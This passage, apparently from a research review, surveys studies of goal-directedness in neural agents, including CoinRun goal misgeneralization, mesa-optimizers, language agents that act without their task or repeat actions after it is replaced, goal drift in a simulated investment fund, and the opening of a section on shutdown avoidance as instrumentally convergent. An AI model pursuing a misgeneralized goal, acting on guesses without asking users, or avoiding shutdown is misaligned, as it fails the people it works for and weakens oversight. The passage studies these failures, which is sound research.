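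The evidence that either would take up a new goal is much weaker. Bush and colleagues' altered levels add boxes and targets, remove the keeper, or change the walls, but none makes it bad to have a box on a target. Their interventions forced the network onto a longer route, but counted as successful only if it still finished the level. The board also cannot show that targets have become worthless, so the network would presumably keep filling them. Someone could still aim it at other squares by drawing the targets there, so it is retargetable in a limited way.

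In a supplementary experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether a network can respond to new values. They trained a similar network to move between 32 places along fixed connections. In every episode they shuffled the rewards: one random place was worth 5, ten were worth 1 and the rest were worth −1. The network received the full list of rewards as an input and had five steps of computation before it made five moves.

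The rewards can be arranged in more than a billion ways, far more than the number of training episodes. Almost every episode therefore has a new arrangement, so storing one response for each hidden state would not work. With its weights frozen, the network came close to the best possible score on arrangements that were not in its training. It beat a player that always took the shortest path to the largest reward, and its estimate of how much reward it would collect improved during the five thinking steps.

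This network comes close to passing the devaluation test. If the place worth 5 becomes worth −1, the list changes, and the network can plan for the new values before revisiting that place. This works because the list is part of the network's input and kept changing during training. If a place lost its value and nobody updated the list, nothing in the input would lead the network to avoid that place.

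### When the trained network is itself an optimizer

Alignment researchers have a word for a trained network that carries out its own search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the model sits one level below the training process that produced it.)

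The definition concerns what happens inside a system, however it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-objective" for the objective a mesa-optimizer uses in its search, and "behavioural objective" for the one an observer would infer from what the system does. The alignment sense of "goal-directed" in the earlier sections is closer to having a useful behavioural objective.

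Hubinger and colleagues worry about mesa-optimizers because training selects a mesa-objective only for doing well in training, so it may differ from the objective the programmers specified. In new conditions, they expect the system to pursue its own objective more robustly, because it computes its actions from that objective. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) connects mesa-optimization with the planning that such networks learn. But Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

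The Sokoban network is the better candidate of the two because it builds and revises plans, and those plans control its moves. But Bush and colleagues have not identified an explicit objective, some part of the network that scores a plan by how many boxes reach their targets. The objective might be built into the search, since routes that grow backward from targets will tend to end at targets, but that would not be enough on a strict reading of the definition.

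The two-step network is harder to classify. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, and this network has learned one. But if Ji-An and Mattar are right, it mostly infers which of two states it is in and gives the stored response, which involves little search. The network with the list of rewards has an explicit objective in its input and seems to plan, although nobody has traced a search inside it as Bush and colleagues did in a network that plays Sokoban.

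### The three questions for the planning networks

If a box on a target lost its value, the Sokoban network would probably keep pushing boxes there, because its input would not show the change. The two-step network adapts when a room stops giving rewards, but only after it has received some results, and the test used in psychology provides no such feedback. The network that receives a list of rewards can adapt as soon as the list changes.

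The Sokoban network still performs well with new levels, extra boxes and moving walls. The two-step network adapts when the better room changes, but it might do badly if going left started to lead mostly to the blue room. That never happened in training, and a stored response such as "when blue is better, go right" would then be wrong.

The Sokoban network drops plans that would block a corridor it needs. A clear corridor is useful for many plans, but there is no evidence that the network keeps one clear when its current plan doesn't depend on it. The network also does better with more time to think, which is useful for almost any goal. But the researchers made it wait, so the improvement doesn't show that the network would seek extra time.

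## Game agents that pursue the wrong goal in new levels

The Sokoban network kept pushing boxes onto targets in levels unlike those it had trained on. Agents trained on other games have also kept their skills in new levels, but used them to reach something training never rewarded. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game.

### The coin that moved

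*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game for testing how well agents cope with new levels. The player starts at the far left and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. Its network receives the current picture and has no memory of earlier ones. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. It still got past the obstacles, but it generally ran to the end of the level and collected the coin only when it was in the way.

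In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often this happened. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

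Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. The larger this share, the less often the agent ran to the end without the coin. One commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), which presented the results online, read its graph as showing that 2% was enough to cut these failures to about a third. A few informative levels do not always help so much. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes agents that trained in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in one corner. If training drew its levels at random, the agents earned little reward once the cheese could be anywhere. Other training methods seek out levels where the agent does worse than it could. These methods sometimes fixed the problem, because they made the rare levels more common in training.

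Armstrong and colleagues give a formal definition, based on the one in the original work. Let $R$ be the intended reward, $\pi^R$ a policy that maximizes it, $\mathcal{E}$ the training levels and $\mathcal{E}'$ the test levels. A policy $\pi$ misgeneralizes if there is some other reward function $R'$ for which

$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \text{ on } \mathcal{E}, \qquad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \text{ on } \mathcal{E}'$$

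In CoinRun, $R$ rewards getting the coin and $R'$ rewards getting to the right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires the system to still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, but does not require it to contain any representation of a goal.

### A goal of reaching the end, or a habit of running right?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues call the CoinRun policy "goal-directed" in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One could also say it has a habit of running right, which training reinforced because the coin was always on the right. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour in ordinary levels and in levels where the end wall is further to the right, but other changes would make their predictions differ.

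| Change to the level | If the goal is the end wall | If the agent runs right from habit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent pass through the end wall | It stops at the wall or comes back | It keeps going | It kept going |
| Block the route so that the only way round starts to the left | It goes back and round | It pushes against the barrier | Not reported |
| Reverse the level, with the end on the left | It runs left | It pushes against the wall behind its starting point | Not reported |

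Koch and colleagues ran the test with the permeable wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The network also has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin did not clearly change it. So neither the coin nor the place that the critic rated highest guided the part of the network that picks actions.

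This result is evidence against the agent having a goal of reaching the wall, but it might still have a goal of getting as far right as possible. Its behaviour is also more flexible than "habit" suggests, since it has to time its jumps differently in every level. The blocked route would be the most informative test, because only an agent heading for a place would have a reason to detour left. Reversing the level would be harder to interpret, since the network may fail on an unfamiliar picture. When Shah and colleagues flipped another agent's view upside down, that agent got stuck and did nothing coherent.

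A second experiment by Koch and colleagues is closer to the blocked-route case. They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. Their mazes have only one route between any two squares, and the route to the corner often leads away from it for a while, so an agent that just moved up and right would soon get stuck in a dead end. Koch and colleagues classify both agents as having learned a simple rule about actions, but the maze agent seems better described as heading for a destination.

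They also tried a formal way to tell the two apart, similar to the score for the mouse and its cheese. It compares how well two families of models predict a path: "agents", which head for some square, and "devices", which respond in a fixed way to whatever is directly in front of them. For a path that leads to the goal's old position, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent models and 30 under the device models, so the agent models made the path about $e^{15.9}$, or 8 million, times more probable. The method therefore classifies going to the wrong place as goal-directed. For a path that wandered until it met a memorized route, the figures were 72 and 69, slightly favouring the devices. But the researchers generated these paths artificially, and the CoinRun network receives much more input than the square ahead, so a richer set of fixed responses might still explain what it does.

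### Training on one goal after another

The CoinRun agent went through one stage of training, but developers now train most advanced AI systems in several. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what agents in mazes pursue after training on one goal and then another. Each maze contained a goal object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. The agent earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step.

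Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each, then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals, for a total of 108 agents. Another 190 had a worthless second object in the maze during at least some of their training.

To find out what the agents preferred, Brown and Young put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. The objects included a new colour and two new shapes, making 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. If every object has a score, and the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference,

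$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

then scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the rest, leaving out near-ties. This makes the agents predictable in the way that alignment researchers care about, though a set of automatic responses of different strengths could be just as consistent.

Shape usually attracted the agents more than colour did. The cross was the most attractive feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the least. But an agent trained on a red diamond mostly went for red things. In an earlier experiment by Koch and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem nearly always chose a yellow star over a red gem. So shape may not generally matter more than colour.

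Early learning also persisted. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Early learning could also limit later learning. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". If a light already signals food, an animal learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

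### Predicting what an agent will prefer

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts these preferences from the training history alone. It describes an agent with ten numbers, $w$, while the real network has 4.8 million parameters. An object with features $\phi$ has the value $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ captures how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. When the object is alone in the maze, the agent's predicted chance of reaching it is $e^v/(1+e^v)$.

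The method then simulates training by adjusting $w$ to raise the chance of reaching the goal. A constant $\tau$ stops that chance from reaching 100%. If there is no second object and a stage runs until nothing changes, the result is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^T \phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^T \phi_g$$

where $\phi_g$ lists the goal's features. The top of the fraction is the gap between the goal's present value and the value at which learning stops. If earlier training has already made part of the goal valuable, the gap is smaller and the agent learns less.

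The table shows what this formula gives with Brown and Young's fitted $S$ and $\tau$, if all values start at 0 for simplicity.

| Feature | Trained on red diamond | Trained on red cross | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.80 | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| Diamond | 0.63 | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| Cross | −0.20 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

Red is already worth 0.80 when the second stage begins, so the cross gains much less than it would in a new agent. The diamond loses almost nothing, because it never appears in the second stage. Adding the features' values gives 1.67 for a red diamond and 1.43 for a red cross, so the formula predicts that the agent would still slightly prefer its old goal to its latest one.

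Brown and Young tested the method by fitting it to three quarters of the training histories and using it to predict the preferences of agents with the remaining histories. They compared it with simpler versions, measuring error as the average KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Method | Error on new training histories |
|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 |
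| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.207 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |

Knowing the earlier stage clearly helps prediction. Knowing the order adds little overall, although order does matter when the two goals share a feature, and Brown and Young suspect their method does not fully capture this. When they fitted the method to every agent, it picked the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when they counted only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage, it also predicted agents with two stages fairly well.

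These are good results for ten numbers, but they come from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one simple kind of maze, with a single training run for each history. Adding up feature values suits objects that combine a colour and a shape, but it may work less well for goals that are harder to split into separate features.

### The three questions for the game agents

When the coin is moved, the end of the level becomes worthless, but the CoinRun agent still runs there. This differs from the rat's test because the coin is still worth having and the agent can see where it is. The CoinRun agent's input, like the Sokoban network's, would not show that the coin itself had become worthless. But Shah and colleagues describe an agent that does receive its past rewards as an input. It had learned to follow a partner that visited coloured spheres in the right order, and it kept following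 when the partner took a wrong order, even as the penalties added up. An agent can therefore receive information about value and still not act on it if training never made that information useful. Brown and Young's agents kept their early preferences after the reward had moved to another object, but they could learn in the second stage that the old goal had become worthless only if it appeared there as the second object.

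How well the agents cope with changed conditions depends on which outcome is measured. In new levels, the CoinRun agent reliably reaches the right-hand side but often misses the coin, and the maze agent finds its way to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Both competently pursue an outcome that no longer brings the reward that made them pursue it. Assuming that they are after the coin or the cheese, because training rewarded those, would lead to poor predictions of their behavior. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that editing 11 channels that track the cheese inside a maze-solving network made it more likely to head for a chosen square, though moving the cheese worked better.

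Some game agents collect more resources than they need. Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for opening chests. Each chest used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, and sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in short episodes where monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in longer episodes didn't do this. Neither case is power-seeking in the sense of gaining means to many outcomes, because keys open only chests and shields stop only monsters. But they show that an agent can stockpile a resource because collecting it led to reward in training, without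 working out what the resource is for.

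## Language agents that keep acting after their task is changed

The CoinRun agent's only input was a picture of the level, so nobody could tell it to get the coin. A language agent is a language model that acts on a written task. At each step, it reads the task, its earlier actions and their results, and then writes its next action. Researchers can therefore change the task halfway through, leave everything else the same, and see whether the next action changes.

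### Acting without a task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) first tested agents without a task. They took 400 moments from the middle of recorded runs and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The runs came from three simulated environments: ALFWorld, where the agent moves objects around a household; ScienceWorld, where it carries out simple science experiments; and WebShop, where it buys products from an online shop. The agent still received its earlier actions, the current situation and the available actions, but not its earlier reasoning, which might have revealed the task. They prompted it to write out its thinking and then either act or ask the user a question.

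Five models each gave ten responses at every moment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. It asked for the task in the rest. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, acted in more than 90% of its responses in each environment.

The stronger models asked more or less often depending on what the context suggested. Liu and colleagues used written rules to sort the moments into two groups. In "cued" moments, the record suggests a concrete next step. For example, the agent has picked up a phone and arrived at a closed safe, which it could open. In "open" moments, the agent still has to choose an object, a place or a procedure. The table shows how often each model acted.

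| Model | ALFWorld, cued / open | ScienceWorld, cued / open | WebShop, cued / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% / 28.9% | 60.2% / 1.8% | 100% / 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.7% / 14.3% | 58.4% / 13.9% | 99.8% / 92.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.3% / 58.3% | 95.8% / 87.5% | 98.0% / 87.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.3% / 76.9% | 97.2% / 87.5% | 99.2% / 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% / 95.4% | 95.8% / 92.1% | 96.4% / 87.8% |

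The large gaps in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld deserve some caution because the researchers reviewed and adjusted those groups afterwards. The gaps are small in WebShop, where they set the groups before collecting any responses.

In many responses, the agent acknowledged that the task was missing and then acted anyway. In WebShop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in 920 of its 960 actions, and a separate judge model classified all 920 as depending on details the agent did not have. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus had already selected grey on a page selling curtains. It noted that nobody had stated the goal, reasoned that it probably would not have selected grey unless the user wanted it, and bought the curtains.

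This behaviour is a mistake for a shopping agent, but it isn't clearly a habit. The earlier actions came from an agent that knew the task, so they are evidence of what the task was. A person who took over from a colleague and found themselves holding a phone in front of a safe might also open the safe. Cued moments usually contain more of this evidence than open ones. The test therefore shows that models will act on a guess when they could ask, but not whether they would ignore a task they can read.

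A related experiment shows that such guesses can lead to failure. Liu and colleagues gave agents vague or contradictory tasks and let them act right away, but provided the full task to any agent that asked a relevant question. In 82.2% of 2,250 episodes, the agent never asked. This hardly affected GPT-5.6-Sol's performance in ALFWorld, where "kettle shelf" is enough to work out where the kettle goes. In ScienceWorld, where the vague version might leave out which box went with which result, its success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. It failed 62 episodes that it was able to complete when given the full task. In 59 of them it had not asked, though one relevant question would have given it the full task.

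### Replacing the task

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents ignore a task they can read by replacing it with a different one while keeping the page the same. Suppose a recorded run is on a product page and the next recorded action selects blue, but the new task asks for red. An agent that still selects blue is repeating an action that suits only the old task. They built 458 such cases and replayed each one to check that the new task was still achievable. They call the share of responses that repeat the old action "source-action persistence".

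They measured this while training seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce recorded responses. Every training example included its correct, complete task. The table gives four of the models' persistence before training and after 800 updates.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% → 21.1% | 0.5% → 10.2% | 10.0% → 8.6% |
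| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% → 18.9% | 1.0% → 9.1% | 6.3% → 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

Persistence rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Part of the rise might come from learning the answer format, because a response the scoring program could not read never counted as a repeat. But persistence also rose between update 20 and update 800 in 20 of the 21 combinations, and learning the format is a less likely explanation for that rise.

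Most responses did change with the task, but not always to a good action. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on all three environments together. In ALFWorld, the trained model repeated the old action in 7.2% of its responses and chose a next step that the researchers had verified for the new task in 13.3%. Some of the other responses may have been workable alternatives, but many were probably mistakes about how to do the new task, which is a failure of ability. Only the repeated actions are good evidence that the old pattern had overridden the instruction.

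The cause is probably similar to the one in CoinRun. A model can reproduce a recorded purchase by checking the product against the task, or by using the pattern that buying usually comes right after the agent has selected every option. Both methods fit the recordings equally well, so training doesn't favour checking the task. Consistent with this, as training went on, the models put less attention (a measurable weight that a transformer gives to each earlier word) on the words of the task and more on the current observation. This is weaker evidence than the repeated actions, because the words after the task can carry information about it.

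Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the one model tested, Qwen3-4B. After 200 updates, its persistence rose from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld, from 0.5% to 2.6% in ScienceWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, had slightly lowered the same model's persistence in WebShop.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that all began with the agent restating its task, but persistence still increased between update 20 and update 800. In one test, the new task was to put two phones in a safe, and the agent was holding a phone beside a drawer. It restated the new task correctly but then put the phone in the drawer, as the old task required, even though it could have gone straight to the safe.

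This case is hard to explain by a lack of ability, because the model could reproduce the instruction and the action that led to the safe was on its list. It resembles the forgotten chess puzzles, in which Leela's network found the winning move but played a safer one. An agent's correct statement of the goal in its reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the goal controls its next action.

### A penalty for ignoring the task

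Liu and colleagues also tried to train the task back in. Their method compares how well the model predicts the same recorded response under its own task and under a similar but different one. Let $L_{\text{own}}$ and $L_{\text{other}}$ be the model's average prediction loss per token in the two cases, where a lower loss means that the model finds the response more likely. The ratio

$$\rho = \frac{L_{\text{other}}}{L_{\text{own}}}$$

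is high when the response depends strongly on the task and close to 1 when the task makes no difference. If $\rho_0$ is the ratio before training, each example adds the penalty

$$0.3 \times \max(0,\; \log \rho_0 - \log \rho)$$

to the usual training loss. Suppose the losses start at 0.50 and 1.00, so that $\rho_0 = 2$. After some training they are 0.10 and 0.12. The model now predicts the response very well, but almost equally well under the wrong task. The ratio has fallen to 1.2, and the penalty is $0.3 \times (\log 2 - \log 1.2) \approx 0.15$. If the second loss were 0.25 instead, the ratio would be 2.5 and there would be no penalty.

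The penalty lowered persistence during fine-tuning. It also raised average success on kinds of task left out of training, from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B. The other task has to be similar to the original. When it was drawn at random, success stayed close to that of ordinary training, perhaps because the recorded response is already so unlikely under an unrelated task that the comparison teaches the model little.

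For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues used a different version of the method, which takes some of the responses that earned below-average reward and makes them less likely under a similar task too. Persistence ended at 28.4% instead of 34.8% in the shop, and at 8.6% instead of 12.6% in ALFWorld. Both figures are still well above the untrained model's, so the method only reduces the problem.

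### An instruction is not an outcome

Task replacement resembles outcome devaluation, but it changes the agent's instructions rather than the value of an outcome the agent has learned to earn. An agent told to choose red curtains instead of blue ones can read the right choice in its new instructions, whereas a rat in a devaluation experiment isn't given any.

A cached policy can therefore pass the replacement test if its training paired many tasks with many actions, as with the driving network that received its destination as an input. But an agent that follows every new instruction might still keep collecting vouchers after the shop that accepted them has closed, if nobody mentioned the closure in the task.

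Researchers have simulated devaluation in agents that don't use language. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* trained an agent to leave through one of two exits, then switched the goal it observed to the other exit. Agents with less training before the switch behaved less habitually after it. This is close to task replacement, since the agent received a new goal. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* is closer to the rat's case. It changed the value of consuming an outcome from 1 to −1 after between 1 and 40 training sessions, and included a version in which the agent could no longer learn. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) simulated tests in which pressing a lever is no longer rewarded, but its agent kept learning for 750 trials before the measurement, so the result also depends on how quickly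 the agent relearns.

For a language agent, Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, have designed a devaluation experiment:

1. Train an agent with rewards for its responses to certain cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length.
2. Make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment or by telling the agent.
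3. Test both copies without feedback.

The silent version of the second step is more like the rat's illness, and the spoken version is more like telling a person that one wrist is no longer connected to the shock.

Schulz and Scheuber want to use the experiment to compare two theories of compulsive behaviour in people, weak goal-directed control and excess habit. Because both theories predict that an agent may keep responding for a worthless outcome, Schulz and Scheuber add two measurements. They test the agent's knowledge of which response earns which outcome, and they measure its behaviour with the network's direct pathway from cue to response switched off.

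| Theory | When the agent ignores devaluation | Its knowledge of what each response earns | After switching off the cue-to-response pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | After brief and long training alike | Impaired | It still ignores devaluation |
| Excess habit | Only after long training | Intact | It responds to devaluation |

Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on text about habits, so it may act out what that text describes. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber would give a written account of the training to a copy of the agent that has not undergone it, and see whether the copy behaves the same way. They would also have models from other developers predict the results in advance. Switching off a pathway is the most informative measurement because it changes the network and leaves the text unchanged, but researchers must first be able to tell the agent's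 two pathways apart. Nobody has yet shown that this can be done in a large language model agent.

No one appears to have published a devaluation experiment of this kind on a language agent. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or produce comparable states in them. The three that compared rival psychiatric theories concerned disorganized speech, depression and learned helplessness. Testing whether a language agent persists in this way would need only the behavioural part of the design, which should take fairly little compute on a small model.

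### Does the agent use what it can do?

Other experiments make language agents look more goal-directed. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) reports that the tested agents' final actions tracked the decisive piece of information about the current event, but not when the researchers removed or scrambled that information. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' results, because an agent can depend closely on one part of its input and neglect another, and Liu's team's models shifted their attention towards the current observation.

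When an agent falls short of its goal, it may lack the ability to reach it, or it may not be using abilities that it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the formula

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

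where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the agent's score on a task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the score from random actions and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the score it would get by making full use of its abilities. The researchers estimate $R_{\text{able}}$ by testing each necessary skill alone and then simulating an agent that combines them.

In one task, the agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has an error of about 10%. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. The agent's score is its gain over that average divided by the gain its measuring skills allow. An agent that measures well enough on its own to build a 17 cm tower but builds one of 16.5 cm scores $1.5/2 = 0.75$. An agent whose poorer measuring skills allow only 16 cm scores 1 if it builds a tower of that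 height.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then continued without doing so. GPT-4o could build a requested arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1, which represents full use of a model's abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse.

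The models' order stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. But it doesn't measure only effort. If a model learned in training to keep its answers short, careful measuring would conflict with that goal. The score also depends on the assumption that a small task demands less commitment than a large one. Another measure, the number of times an agent chooses to measure a single block, has a problem directly relevant to habits. Everitt and colleagues note that this count cannot distinguish deliberate persistence from a model getting stuck repeating the same output.

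These models are old, and newer ones may use their abilities more fully. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6-Sol also fell short of using its abilities fully when it failed to ask about vague tasks.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals to distinguish its ability to reach a goal from whether it was pursuing that goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move to a goal square on a grid presented as text. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Wall density had a larger effect, with the rate falling from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance.

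The researchers then trained a small network to read the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The decoded map labelled about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal with an inaccurate idea of where things were.

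The figure is probably too high as a measure of how often the agent was pursuing its goal. With only four directions to choose from, and often two good ones, some wrong moves will fit a wrong map by chance. Arghal and colleagues also have not shown that the map guides the moves. Altering the model's activity at a single layer did not change its behaviour, but altering all layers at once did. Still, their method shows why counting errors overstates how often an agent has stopped pursuing its goal.

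Arghal and colleagues also found errors that a poor map would not easily explain. In grids with a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them 67.3% of the time. They suspect that the model has learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, the key triggers a response that serves no purpose in the task, which is close to what psychologists mean by a habit.

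### More drift after longer detours

All the persistence described so far came from training, but an agent can also build up a pattern of behaviour during a single run, while its weights stay fixed. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) studied this in a simulated investment fund. The agent's lasting goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. It was told to maximize profits first, as a means to that end, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to notice when this happened, then invest in low-emission companies and sell the others.

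Arike and colleagues compared each run with one in which the agent had pursued low emissions from the start. If $\phi_{\text{base}}$ is the share of its budget that the agent puts into low-emission companies in the comparison run, and $\phi_{\text{test}}$ is the share after a spell of profit-seeking, then

$$\text{drift through action} = \max(0,\; \phi_{\text{base}} - \phi_{\text{test}})$$

An agent that invests 90% of its budget in these companies in one case and 65% in the other has drifted by 0.25. "Drift through inaction" similarly measures how many of the profitable, high-emission stocks the agent fails to sell.

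Longer spells of profit-seeking led to more drift in all four models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64, when its record exceeded 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs it never drifted through action, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old stocks. The other models also drifted more by keeping old stocks than by buying the wrong ones.

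The length of the record alone did not explain the drift. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with one token repeated to the same length. When they instead filled the agent's earlier turns with meaningless strings, drift increased with the number of such turns, which suggests that agents were copying the pattern of their own past responses. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

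If they are right, the drift resembles a habit formed through repetition alone. But restarting the agent with an empty record would erase the drift, whereas the persistence that Liu and colleagues measured is in the weights.

Some of the drift could be a failure of ability, since the weaker models may have lost track of their instructions. At the end of the hardest runs, where messages also urged the agents towards profit, the researchers asked them to state their goal. GPT-4o mini stated a different goal from the one it was given in a large majority of these runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini therefore often seems to have lost track of its goal, whereas the model that used the drawer could restate its task about the phones but failed to act on it.

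### The three questions for the language agents

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a language agent changes its behaviour when an outcome it was trained to pursue loses its value. When the written task changes, most responses change too, but fine-tuning on recorded runs makes agents more likely to repeat an action that only the old task called for.

The agent on the grid copes with rotated layouts and locked doors, and many of its failures in mazes are more consistent with an imprecise map of the maze than with losing track of the goal. Agents do worse when they have to stop what they have been doing. The investment agents kept to a single goal fairly well when their instructions stressed it, even under pressure from hostile emails and news reports, but they drifted when they had to switch goals.

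The useless keys and unsold stocks look a little like holding on to general means, though a key opens only one door and that grid had none. Money does serve many outcomes, and the investment agents kept profitable stocks after being told to sell. But in a separate experiment with weakly worded instructions and no switch of goals, emails and news reports moved agents away from profit more than towards it. Drift scores were 0.51 to 0.93 when profit was the assigned goal and 0.25 to 0.37 when low emissions were. The comparison is rough because the messages differed between the two cases, but it gives no sign that the agents especially favoured money. The investment agents could equally have kept their stocks because they were copying their own earlier trades, not because they wanted the profits.

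## What the power-seeking theorems require of an agent

Writers on AI risk claim that staying switched on is "instrumentally convergent", meaning that agents with very different goals would all have a reason to do it. Since 2019, researchers have tried to prove versions of this claim by counting the goals for which an agent does better by continuing than by shutting down. A policy that never plans can meet the conditions of most of these proofs, even though the theorems seem to be about planners, which choose means for the sake of ends.

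### Counting goals

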